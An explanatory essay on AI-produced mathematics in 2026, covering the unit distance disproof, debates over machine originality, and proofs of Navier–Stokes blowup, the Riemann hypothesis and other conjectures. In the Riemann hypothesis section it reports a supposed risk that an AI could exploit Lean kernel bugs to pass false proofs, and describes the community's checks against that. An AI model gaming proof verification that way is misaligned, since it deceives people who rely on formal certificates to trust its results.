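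A row of n points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 pairs at that distance, and a square grid has about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that some points diagonal to each other are one unit apart. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the example of a grid with points spaced 1/5 of a unit apart. Since 3² + 4² = 5², a point three steps across and four steps up is exactly one unit away. Each point away from the edges has 12 neighbours at that distance in all. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

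In general, if k is a product of t different primes that each leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, there are 4 × 2ᵗ ways to reach a point at distance √k. Every new prime doubles the number of neighbours, but it also makes k larger, so the grid needs more points to make room for them. With the best choice of k, the grid has about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

unit distances for a constant c. The extra exponent c/log log n shrinks towards zero, extremely slowly, as n grows.

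Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the maximum is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. He later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best known upper bound, from 1984, is about n^(4/3), so the conjecture could have been wrong by a wide margin, but most experts believed it.

### From one number field to fields of growing degree

We can treat each point in Erdős's grid as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Some ordinary primes can be factored in these "Gaussian integers". For example, 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). The two factors are conjugates, meaning that they differ only in the sign of i. If we take t such primes, choose one factor from each pair and multiply them together, we get a vector of the right length, and there are 2ᵗ ways to choose the factors.

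The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, which we get by adding numbers such as i to the fractions and allowing addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The degree of the field is how many fractions it takes to describe one of its elements. It is 2 for a + bi, and 4 if we also add √3. In the larger field, 13 has four factors instead of two, because 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i each split into two factors. The four factors form two conjugate pairs, so 13 now gives four choices.

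What's new's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Terence Tao, shows roughly why this helps. Suppose we use t primes of size about T in a field of degree D, and each prime breaks into D factors. There are Dt/2 conjugate pairs, which give 2^(Dt/2) directions. We need about n = T^(Dt/2) points to make room for them. Since

2^(Dt/2) = n^(log 2/log T),

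the arrangement has about n^(1 + log 2/log T) unit distances.

If D is fixed, n can grow only by using more primes. The small primes soon run out, so T grows and the extra exponent shrinks to zero, as it does for Erdős's grid. The model instead kept the same primes and let the degree grow, so T and the extra exponent stayed fixed. For primes near 100, the formula gives an extra exponent of 0.15.

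That figure is too optimistic because it ignores two problems. Large fields usually lack unique factorization, so many of the choices do not correspond to numbers in the field. Number theorists sort such choices into classes, and any two choices in the same class combine to give a number. If there are h classes, at least one contains 2^(Dt/2)/h choices. The proof therefore needs fields in which h grows more slowly than the number of choices. It also needs the field's elements not to be spread too thinly.

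OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, which contains the proof, uses a theory developed by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich to get an infinite tower of such fields, each containing the one before, in which the chosen primes keep breaking into as many factors as possible. The elements form a grid in a space of D dimensions. Keeping only one complex coordinate of each point flattens the grid into the plane without making any two points coincide. The chosen directions have length 1 in every coordinate, so each gives unit distances in the plane.

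The table compares this with the grid and with a simpler construction that mathematicians later found using Anthropic's model Mythos.

| Construction | Number of primes | Degree of the field | Unit distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's grid | Grows | Stays at 2 | About n^(1 + c/log log n) |
| Mythos | Grows | Grows | At least n^(1 + c/log log log n) |
| OpenAI's model | Stays the same | Grows | At least n^(1 + c) |

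The original proof showed that some fixed c > 0 works, without giving a value. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, simplified the proof to use a single prime, 101, and calculated an extra exponent of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of that paper's nine authors, raised the exponent to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). By July the record was about 0.036.

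These gains appear only for enormous sets of points. Understanding AI built a similar arrangement of 1,345 points and counted 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid with slightly fewer points had 7,632. But the conjecture concerned what happens as n grows without limit, and any fixed positive exponent refutes it.

### What the chain of thought shows

OpenAI gave the problem to a general-purpose model while testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that a researcher entered the problem and the model produced the argument in one go. OpenAI then reran the model on the problem with different amounts of computing. Understanding AI notes that it succeeded about half the time with the most computing, so the first success was not a fluke. A researcher at the University of Michigan also got GPT-5.5, which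 was already public, to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint.

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is 125 pages long. In the early pages, the model tries one arrangement after another and compares each with Erdős's grid. One arrangement uses sums of arbitrary unit-length steps, which gives only about n log n unit distances. Another uses the corners of regular polygons. The model's attempts to prove the conjecture also fail, and it gives a reason each time it drops an approach.

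The model turns to number fields on page 6 but at first finds no gain, because the extra dimensions seem to take away as much as they add. The central idea comes on page 39, where the model assumes "optimistically" that one small prime splits completely in fields of higher and higher degree, works out that this would refute the conjecture, and starts looking for such fields.

About 17 pages later, the model meets a serious obstacle. Forcing a list of chosen primes to break up makes the fields so complicated that the advantage disappears. The model solves this by choosing the starting field first, then looking for primes that already behave well in it. Those primes may be gigantic, which makes the extra exponent tiny but still positive. Near the end, it changes the type of tower to avoid some technical complications.

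If this record is accurate, the model worked out what would have to be true for the construction to succeed and then searched for a way to make it true. That would be much more than retrieving a finished answer or combining facts at random. However, Smithsonian magazine points out that OpenAI published a rewritten summary instead of the model's original output. The summary is therefore weaker evidence of the model's method than the proof is of the model's ability.

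### How original was the disproof?

Most of the ingredients of the proof already existed. Alon and colleagues trace the towers to Golod and Shafarevich, and note that Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers with stronger properties than the proof needs. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar method of sorting choices into classes. Others had used such towers to build error-correcting codes and pack spheres in high dimensions. The new step was to let the degree grow in a problem about points in the plane.

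Sawin explains why people were unlikely to take that step. The obvious way to generalize Erdős's grid is to fix another field and let the grid grow within it. Every field then gives essentially the same bound as the Gaussian integers, so the calculation gives no reason to expect that a higher degree would help. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who later won a Fields Medal, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but it seemed daunting and such attempts often fail. He warns that a proof always looks more obvious once it is finished.

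The experts disagree about how much credit the idea deserves. Arul Shankar calls the proof "extremely ingenious" and thinks it shows that models can have original ideas and carry them out. Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the model had found a counterexample, and less still when he saw that it was a natural, though far from trivial, extension of Erdős's grid. He would have expected a proof of the conjecture to bring powerful new geometric tools, and the disproof has none. Gowers was relieved for a similar reason, and guessed that an expert would have needed only a few short hints to find the counterexample. Understanding AI concluded that the model pioneered no genuinely new techniques.

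Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, thinks the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had looked for one. That may be true, but someone would first have had to suspect that the conjecture was false and that algebraic number theory could refute it. Much of the originality is in making that connection. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), which rated AI models well below experienced mathematicians, also counts recognizing an unexpected connection as a form of creativity.

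Mathematicians' later work is better evidence than their first impressions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture, that for any finite set of numbers, either the sums of pairs or the products of pairs must be almost as numerous as possible. They found sets of real numbers for which this is false. Another mathematician, Cosmin Pohoata, named the technique of letting the degree grow "vertical amplification". So the model's idea was useful beyond the original problem, although people recognized it as a general method and named it.

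Aaronson mentions that the public heard much less about the problems the model failed to solve. This selection effect matters for estimating how often models have good ideas, but a single success refutes the claim that they cannot have any. The imitation argument fails if rearranging known ideas can count as original. If it never counts, the disproof wasn't original, but neither is most of what human mathematicians publish.

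### Klainerman's argument about concepts and theories

Klainerman's argument, published in October 2026, has four steps.

1. The creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts and theories, and proving theorems is mainly a way to validate discoveries.
2. A famous open problem comes with its question already stated, and usually with the relevant concepts and many methods already developed.
3. A system can therefore solve such problems without inventing a concept.
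4. So its solutions do not show that it could invent one.

His best example is from algebra. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then explained which equations have such solutions by studying the symmetries among their roots. Abel had already settled the question, but Galois's theory transformed algebra, and mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof. Counting solved problems would also understate the importance of Cartesian geometry, which at first mostly gave new proofs of old theorems.

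The inference from 3 to 4 is sound, and the unit distance proof, which answered an old question with existing tools, illustrates it. But the argument concerns only what the evidence establishes, and gives no reason to think that machines cannot invent concepts. Klainerman has to rely on two further arguments to support that claim.

One argument that machines cannot be original is that texts leave out the thinking that produced them. Its supporting examples are Einstein, who told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words seemed to play no part in his thought, and Mozart, who wrote to his father that he had finished composing an opera but not writing it down. On this view, a language model learns from finished work, so it never has access to the imagination behind that work.

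The premise is largely true, but a student reading Galois has only the finished text too. Klainerman could answer that students also have years of experience of their own thinking. Reinforcement learning gives a model something comparable, because the results of its own attempts change how it works on later problems. Klainerman mentions this training in a note but doesn't explain why it couldn't fill the gap. The unit distance model produced dead ends and changes of direction even though published proofs omit such steps.

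His other argument is about the objectives used in training, which improves a model by some measure, such as how well it predicts the next word or how often it gets the right answer. He asks what measure could lead to the discovery of calculus or evolution. This is a serious practical difficulty, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a definition is fruitful. It is not an impossibility, though, since natural selection produced people who could invent calculus without rewarding their ancestors for inventing it.

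A program may also be able to partly measure the value of a new definition by testing whether it makes proofs shorter. Klainerman and his collaborators have a proof about the stability of black holes that runs to well over two thousand pages, and he says he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter, more conceptual one. Some definitions would shorten proofs without giving much insight, but the test would capture at least part of what he values.

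### Predictions that AI will build theories

Unlike Klainerman, Tsimerman expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. He made this prediction in July 2026, at the end of his Fields Medal lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. According to Klainerman, who cites an eyewitness report in the magazine *Plus*, the prediction covered new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls it irresponsible, especially because of its effect on young mathematicians. On the day he received the medal, Tsimerman also announced that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI. The job gives him a stake in the company's success, but also a reason to have looked closely at what its models can do.

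Gowers had made a similar guess in May, in a footnote to his comments on the unit distance proof. He expects AI to reach a high level soon at "building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions". The August essay makes the same prediction. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, agrees with Klainerman. He argues that AI may suggest promising questions, but people still have to decide which of them are interesting or deep. This is partly true by definition, because by "interesting" he means interesting to the mathematical community. A machine could still learn to predict the community's judgments, or propose questions that the community comes to care about.

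Aaronson noticed in May that some readers of his blog had already shifted their argument to theory-building. They dismissed Erdős's problems as never having been serious mathematics and said AI had not touched the kind of theory Alexander Grothendieck built in algebraic geometry. He asked them what limit they expected AI to reach, and why. Klainerman's position is more principled, since he values theories over solved problems for reasons that don't depend on what AI has done, but he still needs to answer Aaronson's question.

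There is little direct evidence on whether AI can build theories. The August essay found no case of an AI developing a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. Vertical amplification comes closest to a counterexample, but it is a method for building examples, not a theory comparable to Galois's. Later proofs in 2026 show how much AI has improved at solving problems, but mathematicians have had little time to look for new concepts in them.

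Mathematicians can take years to recognize the value of a good concept. Galois's main paper did not appear in print until 1846, 14 years after his death. The lack of an AI-built theory in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that machines cannot build one. Developers have also mostly tested their models on problems that someone had already stated, and a model given a list of conjectures to settle has little opportunity to propose a new subject.

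## Open problems solved by AI in 2026

In the six months after the unit distance disproof, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Most of the biggest results have formal proofs in Lean. Human contributions ranged from a single prompt to months of expert guidance.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about polynomial maps. Such a map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example,

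F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

sends (1, 2) to (5, 2). Another polynomial map, G(u, v) = (u − v², v), undoes F and sends (5, 2) back to (1, 2).

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. We calculate it from the rates at which the outputs change with the inputs. For F it is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 at every point. Any polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has a constant, non-zero determinant. Keller conjectured the converse, that every polynomial map with such a determinant has a polynomial inverse.

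In the summer of 2026 an AI system found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Checking it takes two calculations. One confirms that the map's Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, and the other confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Mathematicians had already proved that every counterexample over the complex numbers has such a pair of points.

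According to Schneier on Security, the hard part was finding the map among a huge number of possibilities, and the AI seems to have combined learned intuition with extensive computer search. This fits Dean and Naibo's picture of automated mathematics as a search for one checkable object, but not their observation that such searches settle only minor questions, because the Jacobian conjecture was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. People posed the question and developed the theory that makes the check so short.

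In August OpenAI published ten more results, found by an internal version of its model Astra, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives the cost of finding all ten as roughly $2,000 at the prices it charges for its model Sol. The Schneier essay classifies the results up to August as counterexamples or new applications of known techniques, which is a fair description of the summer's results.

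### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν measures how sticky the fluid is, and f is an outside force such as gravity. The left side of the main equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the pressure differences, internal friction and outside force that cause it. The condition ∇ · u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed.

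The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its velocity becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. No real fluid does this, so a blowup would be a failure of the equations. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The official statement, by Charles Fefferman, allows four answers. Two are proofs that the flow always stays smooth without an outside force, and two are examples of a breakdown, which may use a smooth outside force.

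OpenAI announced on 8 September that its system had proved both versions of the breakdown. In the proof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), a smooth force drives a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster, until the flow breaks down. The energy stays finite throughout. This is a counterexample, like the Jacobian one, but showing that the flow breaks down takes a long proof rather than two calculations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a formal version of that proof in Lean.

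The effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Problems. They gave the six remaining problems to a model that had been in training for only a few days. The number of agents rose from about 100 to as many as 10,000, and they solved one of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem. According to OpenAI's figures, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents had a proof after about 88 hours, and formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17. On this problem alone they exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would cost around $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

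OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and directed the agents, but earlier human work mattered more. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to build an outside force that triggers a blowup. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic then used this approach, with a lot of help from AI, to get a blowup in a fluid without friction. They published the result the day before OpenAI's announcement.

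Buckmaster objected that OpenAI had started only after hearing about his work with Alpöge, which the two had been drafting with OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before publication, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It also said it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Even without such data, the rumour was useful because it suggested that current AI could solve a Millennium Problem. Willison wonders whether a rumour of a solution is now enough to make someone spend millions of dollars to solve the problem first.

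### Navier–Stokes without the force

Most specialists care about the equations without an outside force. Howlett reports that on 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that case. The blowup disappears without the carefully designed force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago concluded that the Clay problem was settled but that "the most important problem is unsolved".

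Buckmaster and Alpöge went further on 20 November with a 79-page paper in which a fluid blows up with no outside force, and they credit AI with helping throughout. Their argument depends on a numerical calculation, which can be part of a proof if the program strictly bounds every rounding error and other people can run it. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that the pair had not yet released the calculation, so their result, unlike OpenAI's, came without everything needed to check it.

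### The release of 6 October

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. The papers came from the model it had used on Navier–Stokes. Training had started on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are roughly 9 percent of them.

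| Of the 372 problems | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | 63% | About 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% | About 100 |
| Have a complete Lean proof | 42% | About 156 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 21% | 78 |

By then OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. OpenAI has withdrawn only informal proofs. Aaronson noted on 20 November that nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate.

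The results were cheap. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof therefore cost thousands of times as much as a typical result from the same model a month later. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, so a swarm of 10,000 agents is not essential.

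For most of these results, the direct human contribution was to choose the problem and write the prompt. OpenAI published only ten of the prompts, along with summaries of the model's reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much guidance the others contained. The indirect human contribution was much larger. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he had found for replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The model used it in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems he thinks could hardly be further apart.

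The same collection indicates how important the problems were. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, looked through the group theory part of the list and found almost all the major open problems in the field there. Henry Wilton counted more than a dozen problems that he cares about a lot, but he found that the papers vary wildly in quality and expects checking them to take months.

In one of the papers, the model proves that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers, but the question for fractions was open. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results in the release. The limit applies to AI systems too, because they run on algorithms.

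### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, from 2002, is about puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values and each rule links two variables. The rules are "unique" because the value of one variable in a rule fixes the value of the other. Suppose the values are 0, 1 and 2, that we count in a circle so that 2 + 1 = 0, and that the rules are

y = x + 1, z = y + 1, x = z + 1.

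Setting x = 0 forces y = 1 and z = 2, and the last rule then gives x = 0 again, so all three rules hold. If we change the last rule to x = z + 2, we can satisfy at most two of the three.

We can easily tell whether all the rules can hold together by trying each value for one variable and following the consequences. The problem becomes difficult when a few rules have to fail. Khot conjectured that for any small number ε, once k is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some choice satisfies a share 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles where no choice satisfies more than a share ε. NP-hard means that a fast method for this task would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

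This matters because it explains the limits of many practical methods. One example is Max Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

OpenAI's model proved it, with a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that she could read it only with the help of another AI model. The proof relies on a code, a way of spreading information out so that a few spot checks can detect errors. Researchers had tried the standard codes, but the model invented a new recursive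 construction, which Moshkovitz called "alien craziness". She still suspects that a natural code would work.

The result counts against the August essay's two categories, since it is a general proof and its central device is new. People contributed the conjecture, the framework of codes and tests, and a long record of failed approaches. The release also includes direct proofs of the main consequences, including the one for Max Cut, that do not rely on the conjecture.

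### L = BPL

L is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with very little working memory, proportional to log n for an input of length n. BPL is the same except that the computer may flip coins and may occasionally be wrong. The open question was whether coin flips let the computer answer any questions outside L.

A maze illustrates how random choices might save memory. Suppose it has a million junctions joined by two-way corridors, and we want to know whether any route leads from the entrance to a particular chamber. Recording which junctions we have visited takes about a million bits. A walker who picks corridors at random needs only about 20 bits for the current junction and 60 for a step counter, and a long enough walk will almost certainly find a route if there is one.

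In 2005 Omer Reingold showed how to solve mazes without coin flips, using little more memory. OpenAI's model proved that the same is possible for every problem in BPL, so L = BPL. According to Aaronson, hardly anyone had doubted this, but a group of researchers had specialized in trying to prove it. They had built much of the theory of replacing random choices with calculated ones. The theorem covers every algorithm of this type, so no search for a single example could have established it.

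The release also includes methods for multiplying whole numbers and for computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Aaronson describes n log n as a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The saving is far too small to matter in practice.

### A region with no zeros

Apart from some well-understood cases, every zero of the zeta function is a complex number a + bi with a between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that a is always 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in thin regions near a = 0 and a = 1 that narrow as b grows.

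In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about 1/2, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip contains no zeros. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10⁸⁰, there are around 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes, and the prediction is off by no more than roughly 10⁷⁰. The full hypothesis would bring that limit down to about 10⁴⁰.

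Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for it to differ from the intended theorem. They also report that someone outside OpenAI repeated the check. The proof introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by filtering out other numbers, but its stated contribution is only that it makes two existing methods compatible. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, remarked that nobody had imagined proving something this strong without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI notes that this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used much more computing than average.

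### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later Alpöge released the full proof. One way to picture the result is to compare the primes with a lottery in which each number x has a 1/ln(x) chance of being picked. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the count of actual primes up to n stays within about √n of the lottery's average, which is as close as random variation would lead us to expect. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that hundreds of published theorems begin with "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of them now hold without that condition.

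Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. The company had already published an attempt by Claude in August. The successful proof took months of Alpöge's guidance, so people contributed more to it than to most of OpenAI's October results.

Aaronson expected the proof to stand, but he raised a reasonable concern about relying on Lean. Past bugs in the kernel had allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thought a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws. The checks that the Lean and Mathlib communities completed the next day were designed to rule this out. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof. Volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to that statement. Several checkers, including two with formal proofs of their own reliability,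 then accepted an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect their results.

The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge also announced a proof of the generalized hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions, but the communities' certificate is for the original. A commenter on Aaronson's post suggested that the mathematician Alessandro Masullo might have proved the generalized version some months earlier, in far fewer pages. If so, that would change who was first, but not whether an AI system can help find such a proof.

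None of the checks produces an explanation that a person can follow. The code would fill about 250,000 pages. In *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Forshaw (2026) described mathematicians on 4 December as still "trying to make sense of it". Aaronson thinks distilling the ideas will probably take years. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize, because it wrote the rules before anyone had to consider AI.

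In September, OpenAI's agents tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. The proof appeared eleven weeks later, so the failure did not reflect a lasting limit.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

When an input has a special hidden structure, such as a repeating pattern, a quantum computer can sometimes solve a problem with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis's conjecture implies that on most inputs, an ordinary computer can match a quantum one with only polynomially more reads.

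The two of them had shown how this would follow from a statement about polynomials. Suppose a quantum algorithm reads its input T times.

1. The probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T.
2. If this probability is nearly the same for all inputs, an ordinary computer can use the average and stop.
3. If it varies, then according to the conjecture some single bit has a substantial influence on it. The ordinary computer reads that bit and puts its value into the polynomial.
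4. It repeats the procedure with the simpler polynomial that results.

For most inputs the probability settles down after a moderate number of reads. What nobody could prove was that step 3 always works.

In early November, an AI research system found a proof that settled a longstanding question about quantum speedups, The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The startup Physical Superintelligence built the system, which used an Anthropic model that was not public and found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate, and experts have read and understood it, which makes it much better understood than the Riemann proof. People posed the question, reduced it to polynomials and built the system.

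### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It compares two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

determinant = ad − bc, permanent = ad + bc.

The determinant and the permanent of a square table are both sums of products that take one entry from each row and column, but half of the determinant's terms have minus signs. For a 20-by-20 table, each sum has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find the determinant in several thousand steps, but the best known methods for the permanent take roughly 2ⁿ steps for an n-by-n table.

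Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for the permanent, meaning that no scheme of additions and multiplications computes it with a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must be at least

exp(c (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c (log n)^(1/3))

for some constant c > 0. The exponent on the right grows without limit, though very slowly, so the whole expression eventually overtakes any fixed power of n. It is still far below 2ⁿ. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

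Both proofs compress a supposed fast method and then use diagonalization, which constructs something that differs from everything on a list. The same type of argument is behind the halting problem. A large class of other arguments probably cannot prove results like this, but diagonalization avoids that obstacle. People supplied the conjecture and this old technique. The proofs do not use Geometric Complexity Theory, an elaborate programme that Ketan Mulmuley started to attack the same question. Both proofs have formal versions in Lean.

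The result is a simpler relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Aaronson had been 97 percent confident of P ≠ NP. He lowered this to 95 percent when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long such problems take to solve, and raised it to 96 percent after the Valiant proofs.

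On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for connecting all the points of a network as cheaply as possible. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network. The previous best method was very slightly slower, and closing the gap had been an open problem for decades. The three researchers credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own contribution was to verify the argument and then make it simpler and clearer, which nobody has yet done for most of OpenAI's October papers.

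### Which ceiling claims the results contradict

In 2026, sceptics described AI's successes as only counterexamples, only brute force, only minor problems or only combinatorics. Each claim is about what machines have done so far, so one clear exception refutes it.

| Result | Claims it contradicts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | Only minor problems, only combinatorics | A famous problem in algebra, though settled by a counterexample |
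| Navier–Stokes with a force | Only minor problems, only combinatorics | A Millennium Problem about differential equations |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Only counterexamples, only brute force | A general proof based on a newly invented code |
| L = BPL | Only counterexamples, only brute force | Covers every algorithm of a given type |
| No zeros above 7/8 | All four | A general theorem about the zeta function that few experts thought possible |
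| Riemann hypothesis | All four | A general proof of the most famous open problem |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Only counterexamples, only brute force | A general theorem about polynomials |
| VP ≠ VNP | Only counterexamples, only brute force, only minor problems | Rules out every fast scheme for the permanent |

The entries for brute force use the phrase in its narrow sense of testing candidates one by one.

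The results do not contradict Lucas and Penrose's claim that for each machine there is a truth a person could prove but the machine could not, or the theorem that no program can decide every mathematical question. They also do not refute Klainerman's claim that machines cannot invent concepts and build theories. The new code in the Unique Games proof is an invention, but so far it has been used in only one proof. People posed all of these problems, so the results are not evidence that AI can choose good questions. P versus NP is still open, so the claim that no AI system has settled it remains true.

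## Comparing people and machines on competitions and benchmarks

Competitions and benchmarks give people and machines the same questions and score both against known answers. The scores also depend on the test conditions, which usually differ, so a higher score does not necessarily show who is better at mathematics. A student at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) works alone with pen and paper, while a company can run many copies of a model and submit the best answer.

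### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics to comparisons of people and machines. Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction between competence (being able to do something) and performance (doing it on a given occasion). For example, English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" even though they know the past tense of "swim", because attention and memory are limited.

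Most of Firestone's cases come from image recognition. In one of them, the test handicaps the machine by making it choose from a fixed list of labels. Programs that label photographs sometimes give confident labels to meaningless patterns, and one program called a pattern of black, white and grey bars a crossword puzzle. It could not answer "some bars on a swirling background", so the mistake may not mean that it processes images very differently from people. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

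Another test handicaps people because they see less detail than the program receives. Tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph can make a program mistake a cat for a dog, while people notice nothing. Some of these changes are too small for a screen to display, and the eye blurs others, so they may never reach the brain. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. These changes gave the cat visible doglike features, and people who glimpsed the picture took it for a dog.

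Some differences remain after such corrections. Researchers trained nine networks of a common type to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Firestone accepts this as a real difference between those networks and people, because neither eyesight nor a restricted list of answers explains it.

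Constraints in mathematics tests can also make people and models fail at problems they could otherwise solve. A student who solves an olympiad problem an hour after the exam gets no marks for it. Lawsen found that models which failed to write out every move of a long Tower of Hanoi solution could still write a program that printed the moves. However, any failure could be blamed on the test, so anyone who thinks a constraint caused a failure should remove it and repeat the test, or give a good reason why the constraint matters.

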